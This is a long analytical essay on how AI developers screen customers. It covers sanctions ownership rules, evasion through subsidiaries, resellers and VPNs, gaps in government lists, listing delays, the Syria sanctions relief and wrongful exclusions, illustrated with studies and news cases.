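The Treasury's 50 percent rule covers companies at least half owned by blocked parties, directly or through other companies. JD Supra explains that a single blocked party originally had to reach the threshold alone, but since August 2014 the Treasury has added separate blocked owners' stakes together. Commerce copied the current version in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which applies to companies owned by parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and parts of the SDN List.

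BIS illustrates the rule with four companies, of which only A and B are on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of C and B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so C counts as listed. C owns 50 percent of D. Because C counts as listed, its whole stake in D counts, and D comes under the rule too.

A and B have a much smaller economic stake in D than this suggests. A's share of D's profits is 0.35 × 0.50, or 17.5 percent, and B's is 0.15 × 0.50, or 7.5 percent. If D and C paid out all their profits, A and B would together receive 25 cents of each dollar D earned, and unlisted shareholders would receive the rest. The calculation starts again at each level, so a company half owned by D would also count as listed, even though A and B's combined economic stake in it would be 12.5 percent.

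If B sells one percentage point of C to an unlisted buyer, A and B together hold 49 percent of C, and C no longer counts as listed. C's half of D then stops counting as listed ownership, so D no longer counts as listed either, although the listed companies' economic stake in D has only fallen from 25 percent to 24.5 percent. If A buys the point instead, C and D both still count as listed.

The same method can overlook very large stakes. OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* gives the example of a blocked person who owns 25 percent of each of two companies, which together own all of a third. The blocked person's economic stake in the third company is 25 percent, the same as A and B had in D, but this company is not blocked because the person owns less than 50 percent of each company in between. In a more extreme hypothetical case, a blocked person owns 49 percent of a firm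 directly and 49 percent of a second company that owns the firm's other 51 percent. The person's economic stake in the firm is 49 + (0.49 × 51), or about 74 percent, but the rule counts only the 49 percent held directly, so the firm is not blocked.

Counting this way makes some sense if the aim is to track control rather than profit, since whoever has a majority at one level can usually decide what happens at the next. It makes less sense at exactly 50 percent, because A and B together can block a shareholders' vote in C but cannot win one without help, and they may not be allies. The rule's main advantage is that a compliance officer with a shareholder register can apply it without judging anyone's motives.

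If C counts as listed, it is also subject to the strictest licence terms that apply to any of its owners. In BIS's example, A needs a licence for everything under the export regulations and can expect a refusal, while B needs one for a narrower range of goods and its applications are decided case by case. A's terms apply to C, and would still apply if A held the 15 percent stake and B the 35 percent stake. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this goes further than the Treasury's rule.

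The rule applies only downwards, from owner to subsidiary. It doesn't cover a listed company's unlisted parent or, it seems to follow, the parent's other subsidiaries. It also doesn't cover American companies with listed foreign owners, because it concerns exports.

The Affiliates Rule would make screening by name much less useful. BIS acknowledged that the government's combined screening list would no longer include everyone who needed a licence. Exporters would have to work out the ownership themselves and would be liable for mistakes, even those made in good faith. An exporter who knew that a listed party owned part of a customer, but not how much, would have to find out the size of the stake, apply for a licence or find an exemption. BIS expected only about 170 additional licence applications a year from the Entity List part of the rule. That figure probably understates the rule's effect,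 because a seller who is unsure can turn the customer away instead of applying.

### What a sale of one point leaves behind

B's sale changes C's status immediately, but the same people may still run C. BIS treats a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or directors in common with one, as a warning sign that calls for more investigation. OFAC urges caution with companies that blocked people control but own less than half of, since it may list those companies later. A blocked executive also cannot sign a contract with an American developer, even on behalf of a company that is not blocked.

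Under the Treasury's rule, if C had counted as blocked and an American firm already held property of C's, that property would stay frozen after the sale unless OFAC agreed to release it or took an owner off the list. OFAC defines property broadly enough that the term would probably include an unused balance of prepaid model credits. The developer could then be free to accept new business from C while still having to keep the earlier balance frozen.

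In March 2026 OFAC published guidance on "sham transactions", in which a blocked party appears to give up an asset but secretly keeps an interest in it. The warning signs include a sale to a relative, an unreasonable price, a date close to the sanctions and a seller who stays involved. People can also have honest reasons for transferring property to relatives or selling it soon after sanctions arrive. The law firm Davis Polk objects that the guidance blurs a clear line between ownership and control, and that OFAC gives no examples of how a firm could satisfy itself that a warning sign was harmless. It points to cases in which OFAC penalised firms that had relied on legal advice based on OFAC's own published rule. A developer can therefore no longer clear a customer just because a blocked party owns only 49 percent of it. The developer also has to ask whether the blocked party sold shares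 to get below 50 percent and, if so, to whom, when and for how much.

### Four tests applied to the same firm

Access rules use several versions of the ownership test, and small differences in wording produce different results. In the table below, A and B have their head offices in Shenzhen. C's head office is in Singapore, where many small investors hold the rest of its shares, and A has the right to appoint C's chief executive. The logistics company's unlisted Shenzhen parent owns 60 percent of it.

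| Test | Logistics company | C before the sale (50 percent) | C after the sale (49 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do listed companies own at least half? | No | Yes | No |
| Do companies headquartered in China own more than half? | Yes | No | No |
| Does a company in China control it? | Yes, presumably | Probably | Probably |
| Is its ultimate parent headquartered in China? | Yes | Only if A counts as its parent | Only if A counts as its parent |

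The logistics company does worse than C on most of these tests, although the US government suspects both of C's largest shareholders and none of the logistics company's. This is because only the first test is based on suspicion of particular owners, while the others are based on a connection to a country. The choice between "at least half" and "more than half" matters because partners in a joint venture often split the shares equally. C falls just short of the majority threshold in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic could still refuse it because A controls it.

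Control is the best of these tests in principle, because it concerns who can give orders. It is also the hardest to apply, because rights such as A's power to appoint the chief executive are usually set out in private shareholders' agreements. A developer might reasonably use the arithmetic for everyone and ask for those agreements only from customers who want its most dangerous models.

### When nobody can name the owner

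All of these tests depend on the developer knowing who the shareholders are. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman studied how easily a customer can hide this information. A shell company has no real business. Most are legal and serve ordinary purposes such as holding shares, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is useful to criminals. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients should therefore collect proof of identity.

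The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what documents they would have to provide. Some emails appeared to come from an ordinary customer, while others suggested corruption or links to terrorism. The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so differences in the replies reflected the customer's profile and not the kind of firm that received the email.

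Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no documents at all. Firms were less likely to answer a customer who looked corrupt, but those that did answer were less likely to demand certified documents. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, but offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them less likely to comply.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the experiment, reports that an untraceable company was three times as hard to get in a tax haven. A developer that scores customers by place of registration may therefore misjudge them, because a company from a respectable jurisdiction could have hidden its owner more easily than one from a Caribbean island.

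These percentages cover only the firms that replied. Many did not, some perhaps because they were suspicious. The experiment also measured offers, not completed sales, so a few firms may have asked for a passport before completing a sale. It dates from around 2011, and governments have tightened the rules considerably since. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports initial results from a repeat in 2020 and 2021, with 5,400 new approaches. The repeat found no improvement in compliance, and a possible decline.

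*Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (2022) describes a later experiment in which the researchers sent about 5,000 emails asking for shell companies and business bank accounts, half of them in the names of Russians who were actually under sanctions. According to a summary by the University of Texas at Austin (2023), sanctions dating from 2012 became effective only after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The names had been public for ten years, but many firms apparently began to check them, or to care about the result, only once the war brought more scrutiny.

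An AI developer has its own ways of finding out about a customer, but when it asks for proof of who owns an applicant, it often depends on paperwork that started with a company-formation agent.

### The Singapore arms of three listed companies

Some of the best-known sales to Chinese-owned firms involved no concealment. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that the sales were legal but revived an American debate about whether AI models should be restricted like advanced chips.

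The 1260H list does not bind private sellers, and OpenAI and Google both offer their services in Singapore. Even if BIS brought the Affiliates Rule into force, a 1260H listing alone would not trigger it. Both companies knew whose subsidiaries they were serving and had decided to accept them, although The Next Web calls Singapore a "side door", which suggests that the buyers slipped past a check.

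A Singapore office is also weak evidence of evasion. In *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, Ang (2026) describes firms from China, Korea, Japan and the United States using the city as a regional base because of its universities, stable regulation and closeness to customers. One executive told Ang that some of his Chinese customers' researchers could not leave China without informing the government, so the companies needed local staff abroad.

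Ang also reports a case that supports the critics. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and in December agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing moved to block the deal and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo it. Being a Singapore company did not protect Manus, because it still had operations in China. A check on headquarters would have treated Manus as Singaporean while Chinese officials could still overrule its owners. This case is better evidence of Beijing's reach than the general statement that Chinese law can compel companies. However, the order concerned the sale of a company, and it does not show that officials have demanded what a Singapore subsidiary learned from an American model.

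### Ant, ByteDance and personal accounts

Anthropic does not accept Chinese-owned companies as customers, but employees at some of these companies used its models anyway. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), an Investing.com summary of Financial Times reporting, describes how they got access. The financial company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts tied to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through software that hides a user's location. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries that bought access from a cloud provider, or services that relay requests through overseas accounts. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but did not break American or Chinese law.

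A better ownership check would have caught only some of this. Ant's Singapore entity was a real company with a traceable parent, so Anthropic could have identified it from the ownership chain. The ByteDance engineers signed up as individuals, so there was no ownership to check. When a company buys access through a cloud provider, the developer depends on how well the provider checks its customers.

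The reports also weaken the idea that large firms with lawyers and reputations will respect a developer's terms once they know the terms exclude them. But the reports come from unnamed people, and they do not show how many employees were involved or what those employees used Claude for.

### Unofficial resellers

A reseller buys access under its own accounts and sells it to others. Some resellers do this openly, as cloud platforms do under agreements with developers. Others have no such agreement, so the developer sees one customer when there may be thousands, and screening the reseller's name doesn't reveal who they are.

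*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial services that offer well-known models in places where the developers do not. The study started with 2,113 papers with public code from two scientific conferences in 2024. It found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which relied on an unofficial service. A search for the same service addresses in other published code brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Most of the researchers who used them worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration, so a developer could hardly run an ownership check on most of them. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

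Customers of these services may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested three services in detail, using "fingerprinting" to compare each model's characteristic answers with those of known models. Of the 24 model offerings they tested, 11 failed. One Google model scored about 84 percent on a set of medical questions through the official service and about 37 percent through the unofficial ones. Fingerprinting can only show which model was probably answering, but such a large drop in the medical scores is hard to explain by chance.

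A newer test suggests that some resellers deliver the model they advertise and others don't. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relay services, ten of which charged less than the official price. They asked factual questions that the real models answer correctly and likely substitutes get wrong, then compared the answers with those from the official services. In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the ten others differed from the official model, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They retested 35 pairings of a service and a model 11 to 18 days later, and seven had switched between passing and failing. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of input text than the official service counted for identical requests.

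Wu and colleagues did not choose the services at random. They tested from the United States and included only services with an English interface that accepted cards or PayPal, so the results may not apply to a buyer in Shanghai. Still, 11 of the 20 showed no difference in the first round. A customer whom a developer has refused can apparently get the real model through a middleman, but risks paying for a worse one. The customer also has to trust the middleman with its data, because the middleman can read and alter everything it relays.

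### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI bars it

In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tried to measure how much use a geographical ban prevents. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries, and early users needed a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country. The researchers looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Early versions of the model overused certain words, most famously "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They applied the classifier to about 234,000 biomedical preprints and a sample of about 106,000 in fields such as computing, physics and mathematics, posted between 2019 and 2024.

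By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 12.6 percent of preprints overall, about 22 percent of those from China and about 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, and after adjusting for subject and month, use was higher where none of the authors had legal access, by 7.9 percentage points in biomedical preprints and 2.2 points in the other fields. China's first major legal chatbot did not become available to the general public until the end of August 2023, so domestic models probably do not explain how the gap began.

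One objection is that Chinese scientists had more to gain from help with English, and might have used ChatGPT even more without the ban. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about two points higher in the restricted countries. This only partly answers the objection, because China differs from South Korea or Japan in more than access to ChatGPT.

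A separate analysis of the first ten weeks after the release, when ChatGPT had no serious public competitor, found no significant difference between countries with and without access. That result means little, because use was still so rare that the classifier could hardly have detected a gap. It flagged only slightly more biomedical preprints in those weeks than it had flagged by mistake before ChatGPT existed.

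The study also looks only at scientists, who may be better than most people at getting around a restriction and more motivated to try. Polishing an abstract takes only one short request. The study period ended before OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024. The results show that a ban based on location and phone numbers did not keep ordinary use low among researchers, but not how a stricter ban would affect a company that needs millions of answers.

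### Refuse Chinese-owned firms everywhere, or serve them and watch

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who would keep the most advanced models from Chinese firms everywhere, regards export controls as the best tool for slowing China's progress in AI. On this view, where a subsidiary is located does not matter, because the parent benefits from whatever the subsidiary learns or builds. The Manus case gives his position some support, as does the fact that a rule covering all Chinese-owned firms does not depend on whether an agency has listed the right parent.

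OpenAI would rather serve some of these firms directly, so that it can monitor their use. It has suspended Alibaba-linked users, which shows that it sometimes acts on what it sees, but the suspension doesn't show how much it misses. A company that buys under its own name also risks losing its account if it breaks the rules. If OpenAI refused the company, the same employees might buy access through a reseller, where their requests would be mixed with those of other customers.

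The disagreement depends partly on how many refused customers come back by another route. Suppose ten Chinese-owned firms want to use a model for distillation. If the developer serves them openly and catches six in time, four succeed. If it refuses all ten and five return through resellers, where it catches only one in five, four still succeed. The ban works better if fewer than five return and worse if more do. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The comparison also leaves out the harmless firms that the ban refuses.

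The ChatGPT study suggests that many light users would return. Distillation is harder to move to a reseller because it takes a great many requests, and a reseller that secretly substituted a cheaper model would spoil the training data. Large-scale distillation is still possible under a ban, and Anthropic has accused Alibaba of doing it through fake accounts.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring for distillation works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. But the article credits both OpenAI, which serves some Chinese-owned firms, and Anthropic, which refuses them, so the delay doesn't show which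 customers a developer should accept.

Catching six attempts out of ten is not good enough for the most dangerous models. Even for those models, a ban needs checks on the people behind resellers and personal accounts, or it mainly excludes customers who identify themselves. The logistics company told the developer about its Shenzhen parent when asked. A ban would cut off its access because of that answer, while a competitor with the same kind of parent could keep using the model through a reseller that doesn't ask about ownership.

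## Customers the lists miss, catch late or catch wrongly

A harmful customer that no agency has listed doesn't need a reseller. *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* (Jones and Chandler, 2021) describes the American lists aimed at China as a way to keep money, technology and products from the Chinese military. Other American lists grew out of worries about weapons, terrorism and drug money. The officials who compile these lists have little reason to look at a ten-person start-up that has never ordered a controlled part, or at a university laboratory with a few unusual contracts. Police handle fraudsters who want help writing fake invoices, and they generally don't publish suspects' names for companies to screen. The Entity List names only foreign parties, so an extremist in Ohio cannot be on it. American officials also rarely list organisations in allied countries, although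 Commerce did list two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, in 2021.

### How many of the Chinese military's AI suppliers are on a list

Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful AI customers are on a list. The closest measurements cover companies that sell AI to the Chinese military. The American government has spent years looking for such companies, so these measurements should overstate how well the lists catch harmful customers in general.

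The first count of customers the lists miss came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 contracts for AI equipment that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. It identified 273 suppliers and found only 8 percent of them, about 22, in American export-control and sanctions lists. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) identified seven companies that had sold AI chips to the Chinese military, none of which was on an American list of restricted end users.

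A larger follow-up, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), drew on 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. The researchers picked out the AI-related notices with keywords and a language model, and a person settled the cases where the two disagreed. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and researched the 338 that had won two or more. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent where the subsidiary named one. Of the 338, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, 55 were universities or research institutes, and the remaining 40 were state-owned groups. The "vast majority" of the private companies and research institutions were not under American sanctions.

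McFaul and colleagues give no exact share, so their result does not establish whether coverage has improved since 2021. Their study also leaves out suppliers with a single contract, which are probably the most obscure, while the earlier study's 8 percent covers every supplier its researchers identified.

The lists' coverage looks better when measured by contract value than by number of suppliers. The 338 suppliers won contracts with a published value of $387.1 million. The 40 state-owned groups among them won $242.9 million of that, about 63 percent, and several of their institutes are on the Entity List. Contract value may be the right measure for an official trying to slow a weapons programme, but an AI developer has more reason to care about the number of suppliers covered. A Chinese missile conglomerate is unlikely to open an account under its own name, and small private companies are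 likelier applicants. McFaul and colleagues found that two thirds of the private vendors were founded after 2010. Their figures imply that 208 of the 243 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest.

Universities are also hard to screen, even with a list that specialists compiled for the purpose. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, keeps a tracker that rates Chinese universities by their defence ties, which a developer could use to supplement the official lists. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not include the other eight. A developer that refused only those 29 would have accepted the other 22, including Beijing University of Technology, which won three contracts, one of them for a prototype to help swarms of unmanned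 vehicles navigate together.

These numbers are a limited guide to AI access. The notices are public, so they leave out secret purchases, and the category "AI-related" includes virtual reality and logistics systems. A company that once sold the army a drone simulator may want a language model only to answer its customers' emails. The contracts also don't show who used American models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a Chinese military unit that asked suppliers in August 2025 for a system, built on DeepSeek, to translate documents, extract information and analyse flight paths. DeepSeek is a Chinese model that anyone can download, so an American developer could not have prevented that purchase by refusing to serve the supplier.

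A customer that passes every check may sell to organisations that would fail. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that Nvidia names more than 120 Chinese companies as partners, and that at least 23 of them, nearly a fifth, have won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that are on the Entity List because of their military ties. The procurement records do not show Nvidia products in every deal.

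### Countries rated Not Free on the supported-region lists

Developers also screen by country, and Freedom House's ratings can help test whether the countries they leave out are the most repressive ones. Freedom House is an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world. Outside analysts score each country and regional specialists review the scores, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026*. The 2026 edition covers 195 countries and 13 territories and rates 67 of them Not Free, as the campaign group Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports. The table compares the 59 countries among those 67 with the places where OpenAI offered its API and those listed in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, both as of spring 2026.

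| Not Free countries | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| On both companies' lists | 38 | Among them Azerbaijan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam |
| On OpenAI's list only | 13 | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen |
| On neither list | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela |

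OpenAI therefore supported 51 of the 59, or 86 percent, and Anthropic supported 38, or 64 percent. Neither company can be choosing countries mainly by how free they are, because both support Turkmenistan, which has one of the lowest scores in the world, and neither supports Kosovo, which Freedom House rates Partly Free. Eight of the 59 are missing from both companies' lists. Seven of them have been under broad or heavy American sanctions in recent years, and the eighth is China. The companies don't simply copy Country Group D:5 either, since both serve two of its members, Haiti and Zimbabwe, and OpenAI also serves a third, Somalia.

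The count does not show that either company is helping dictators. A student in Cairo and the Egyptian interior ministry are both in Egypt, and the lists of supported countries don't distinguish between them. People who live under censorship may benefit more than others from a foreign source of information. Limiting access to countries rated Free would also exclude most of the world's people, since only 21 percent live in those countries, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

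A rating of this kind is more useful when the customer is a government. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by writers of a Freedom House report on internet freedom, urges companies to investigate the human rights risks of building AI for governments, particularly those with a record of digital repression. It does not propose refusing service to everyone who lives in those countries.

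### An Israeli intelligence unit on Microsoft's servers

In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

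Microsoft could not have caught this case by checking lists. Neither the unit nor the ministry was under US sanctions, and Israel is a US ally that Freedom House rates Free and where both OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services. An ownership check would not have helped either, because Microsoft already knew its customer was the Israeli military.

Microsoft said it did not know what the unit was storing. That spring it had announced that a review found no evidence its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft does not normally read what customers keep on its servers, and for the second review it relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. The reporters drew on leaked documents and interviews.

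Journalists are an unreliable substitute for a list because they find only what someone is willing to leak. They took about three years to find this, and Microsoft took another seven weeks to act. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft's employees had also been protesting against its Israeli contracts for months, so the article may not have been the only reason for the decision. The case concerns storage more than access to a model, but a developer that serves a friendly government's police or army could easily face the same problem.

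### Where the time goes before a listing

When the American government does list a harmful customer, it often does so years after the harm began. Someone outside first has to discover the harm. An agency then has to nominate the customer, the committee votes, and Commerce publishes the entry. Screening software companies then update their databases, and the developer rescreens its customers and closes the account.

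The steps after the nomination are usually short. Under the export regulations, the committee should vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless it unanimously agrees to wait. A developer that screens its customers once a month will learn of a new entry about 15 days late on average. Most of a long delay therefore comes before the nomination, while nobody outside the customer knows what it is doing or while officials know but have not yet nominated it.

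The Xinjiang listings of October 2019 came about two years after the first public evidence. In October 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, was helping the police build a database of people's voices, including in Xinjiang, where China was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. On 7 October 2019 Commerce announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over abuses in the region, effective two days later. They were Xinjiang's public security bureau, 19 bodies under it and eight companies, including iFlytek, the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition company SenseTime.

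iFlytek's business partly outran its listing. It reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, in 2021, but McFaul and colleagues cite evidence that the people who ultimately benefited from the new ownership were iFlytek executives. In 2023 and 2024, iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related military contracts, more than any other private company in the study. An ownership rule would probably not have helped, because Commerce had listed the company and not its executives.

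The agencies can apparently move quickly when they want to. American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon on 4 February 2023, and six days later Commerce put six organisations connected with the balloon programme on the Entity List. It did not add the Aerospace Information Research Institute, a large Chinese research body, until September 2025, about 31 months after the shootdown. Commerce cited the institute's "connections to China's High Altitude Balloon program," as quoted by Kharon. Officials may have needed that time to find the evidence, or they may have had it and hesitated to list such a prominent institution, but the published notice doesn't show which.

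Commerce put Inspur Group, one of China's largest makers of servers, on the Entity List in March 2023, but its separately registered subsidiaries could still buy American technology. Commerce added six of them in March 2025, a month in which it listed 80 organisations, more than 70 of them Chinese, TechSpot reports. The subsidiaries were easy to find, since the main one trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange, so the time needed to identify them cannot explain much of the two-year delay. Even publication can take months. The Pentagon withdrew its 2026 additions to the 1260H list in February and reissued most of them in June.

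These cases are well known partly because the delays were long, so they are a poor guide to the typical delay. But they do show a limit to what better software could achieve. A developer that screened its customers every night instead of every month would have stopped iFlytek about two weeks sooner. The evidence had been public for two years by then, and a developer that had read the Human Rights Watch report could have acted in 2017.

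### Syria after sanctions

Lists can also keep people out after the original reason has gone. Rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. The following month, a US Treasury licence allowed some dealings with the country but did not mention internet services or digital tools. The advocacy group Access Now complained about the omission in Scoop's *Access Now Demands U.S. Lift Sanctions Blocking Syria's Digital Recovery*.

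The larger change came on 23 May 2025, when the Treasury issued General License 25, a standing permission that needs no application. The digital-rights group EFF expected it to let companies offer services that had never officially been available in Syria. Until then, Syrian programmers could not use Google Cloud or repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and students could not download software for virtual classrooms. The United States ended most of its Syria sanctions programme at the start of July.

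Companies responded at very different speeds. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, stopped classing Syria as a prohibited country and opened to Syrians within weeks of the licence. Apple's products and App Store returned in September 2025, after Commerce created an exception to its licensing rules, according to The New Arab's *Apple products, App Store return to Syria amid US sanctions easing* (2025). Google's Gemini took until 9 September 2026, nearly 16 months after General License 25. Syria's communications ministry announced that day that people could use it without a virtual private network, software that hides a user's location, according to the state news agency's *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN* (Deeb, 2026).

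Some of that caution had a legal basis. The United States at first suspended an important set of sanctions, those under the 2019 Caesar Act, for only six months, according to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA. A company that opened an expensive service during that period might have had to close it again. Syria also remained on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, which brings its own export restrictions, until 24 August 2026 (CNA, *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list*, 2026). Gemini arrived 16 days later, which suggests that Google was waiting for that change, although the timing may be a coincidence.

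In the spring of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic yet listed Syria as a supported country. A Syrian developer asked OpenAI to reconsider in a forum post, *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, which cites a December 2025 Treasury announcement about the end of the trade embargo. In another thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, one user replied that availability also depends on legal, compliance and operational requirements. Another linked to the list of supported countries and added that OpenAI might need more infrastructure.

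### People wrongly caught

Name screening produces its most obvious mistakes when two people share a name. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report contained an alert that he might be on the Treasury's sanctions list. The credit agency, TransUnion, had his date of birth but had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar false alerts. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses over seven months, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that only those people could recover damages over the alerts.

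That case gives a count of errors at one company but not an error rate, because it does not show how many people TransUnion screened. No AI developer appears to have published an error rate for its own screening. Developers may find false matches harder to resolve than a credit agency would, because many of their accounts include no date of birth. Converting names into the Latin alphabet makes the problem worse for some groups. "Zhang Wei" is among the most common names in China, and the Latin spelling can stand for several different combinations of Chinese characters. Asking everyone for a passport would settle most of these cases, but developers would have to collect millions of passports. Better matching would not help people who really are on the list but pose no obvious danger, such as the International Criminal Court judges whom the United States has sanctioned.

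Location checks also go wrong in more ordinary ways. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that someone who has travelled to an unsupported country may still get an error message after returning home, and suggests clearing the browser's cookies. OpenAI also blocks people who pay with a method from outside its supported countries. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* says that a Claude user must be in a supported country and have a phone number from one. The phone number rule makes it harder for someone in Khartoum to get access by hiding their location, but it also keeps out a Sudanese doctor who has fled to Chad, which Anthropic supports, until she gets a phone number from a supported country.

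Far more people are shut out because a company refuses more than the law requires. The 13 countries on OpenAI's list but not on Anthropic's give a rough measure. Both companies are American and must obey the same sanctions, so unless OpenAI is breaking the law, Anthropic is not legally required to exclude those countries altogether. About 500 million people live in them, over half in Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Myanmar, though many have no internet connection. Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" without explaining them country by country. Several of the 13 are at war, and some have leaders or armed groups under sanctions, which makes it more work to check customers there. Anthropic may reasonably have decided that the work was not worth it, but people there are shut out just as they would be under an embargo.

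Companies have a strong financial reason to be overcautious, because governments fine them for serving the wrong customer and almost never for refusing the right one. As a hypothetical example, suppose each customer in a group would bring in $200 a year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty is $500 per customer, so the company does better to refuse them all, even though almost none would cause it trouble. Peter Micek of Access Now said in 2025 that technology companies stay wary of American law "even after the legal bars are lifted".

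When an AI supplier is cautious about where its models are used, other companies' customers can lose access too. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools founded in Prague, says it offers its AI features only in a fixed list of countries because of limits set by the companies that supply its models. A programmer in a country not on the list can buy the same editor as a colleague in Prague but cannot use its AI features, even if Czech law would allow it.

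## Political bargaining over who is listed

Some names are missing from the lists because officials want something from another government. In 2025 the committee that keeps the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. By June 2026 the Trump administration had still not listed them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The news came from Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the matter. An article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), quoted experts who called the delay a positive signal. Both governments therefore apparently see listings as negotiable.

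Critics of this practice often claim both that the lists serve American foreign policy and that bargaining makes a listing or a removal poor evidence of what a company has done. These claims need separate arguments, because a government could use its lists for diplomacy and still list only guilty companies.

The Entity List's official purpose is to serve foreign policy. BIS relies on a 2018 statute that lets it list foreign parties that threaten "the national security and foreign policy of the United States", so an official who delays a listing to keep trade talks going is using a power that Congress granted. The law behind the 1260H list, by contrast, requires the Secretary of Defense to identify each Chinese military company operating in the United States "based on the most recent information available", as quoted by Judge Garcia (2026) in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department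 of Defense*. That reads like an instruction to find facts, which is harder to reconcile with leaving a company off as a favour.

The claim about evidence also requires that officials decide some cases for reasons other than the company's conduct, that those reasons affect which companies are listed and not only when they are listed, and that a developer cannot tell which entries politics has affected.

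### The Pentagon list that vanished for 115 days

On the morning of 13 February 2026, the Federal Register, the American government's official journal, posted an updated 1260H list on its website. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD and dropped two memory-chip makers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). About half an hour later the Pentagon withdrew it without explanation. The notice reappeared the next day and disappeared again that evening, according to Caixin's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026).

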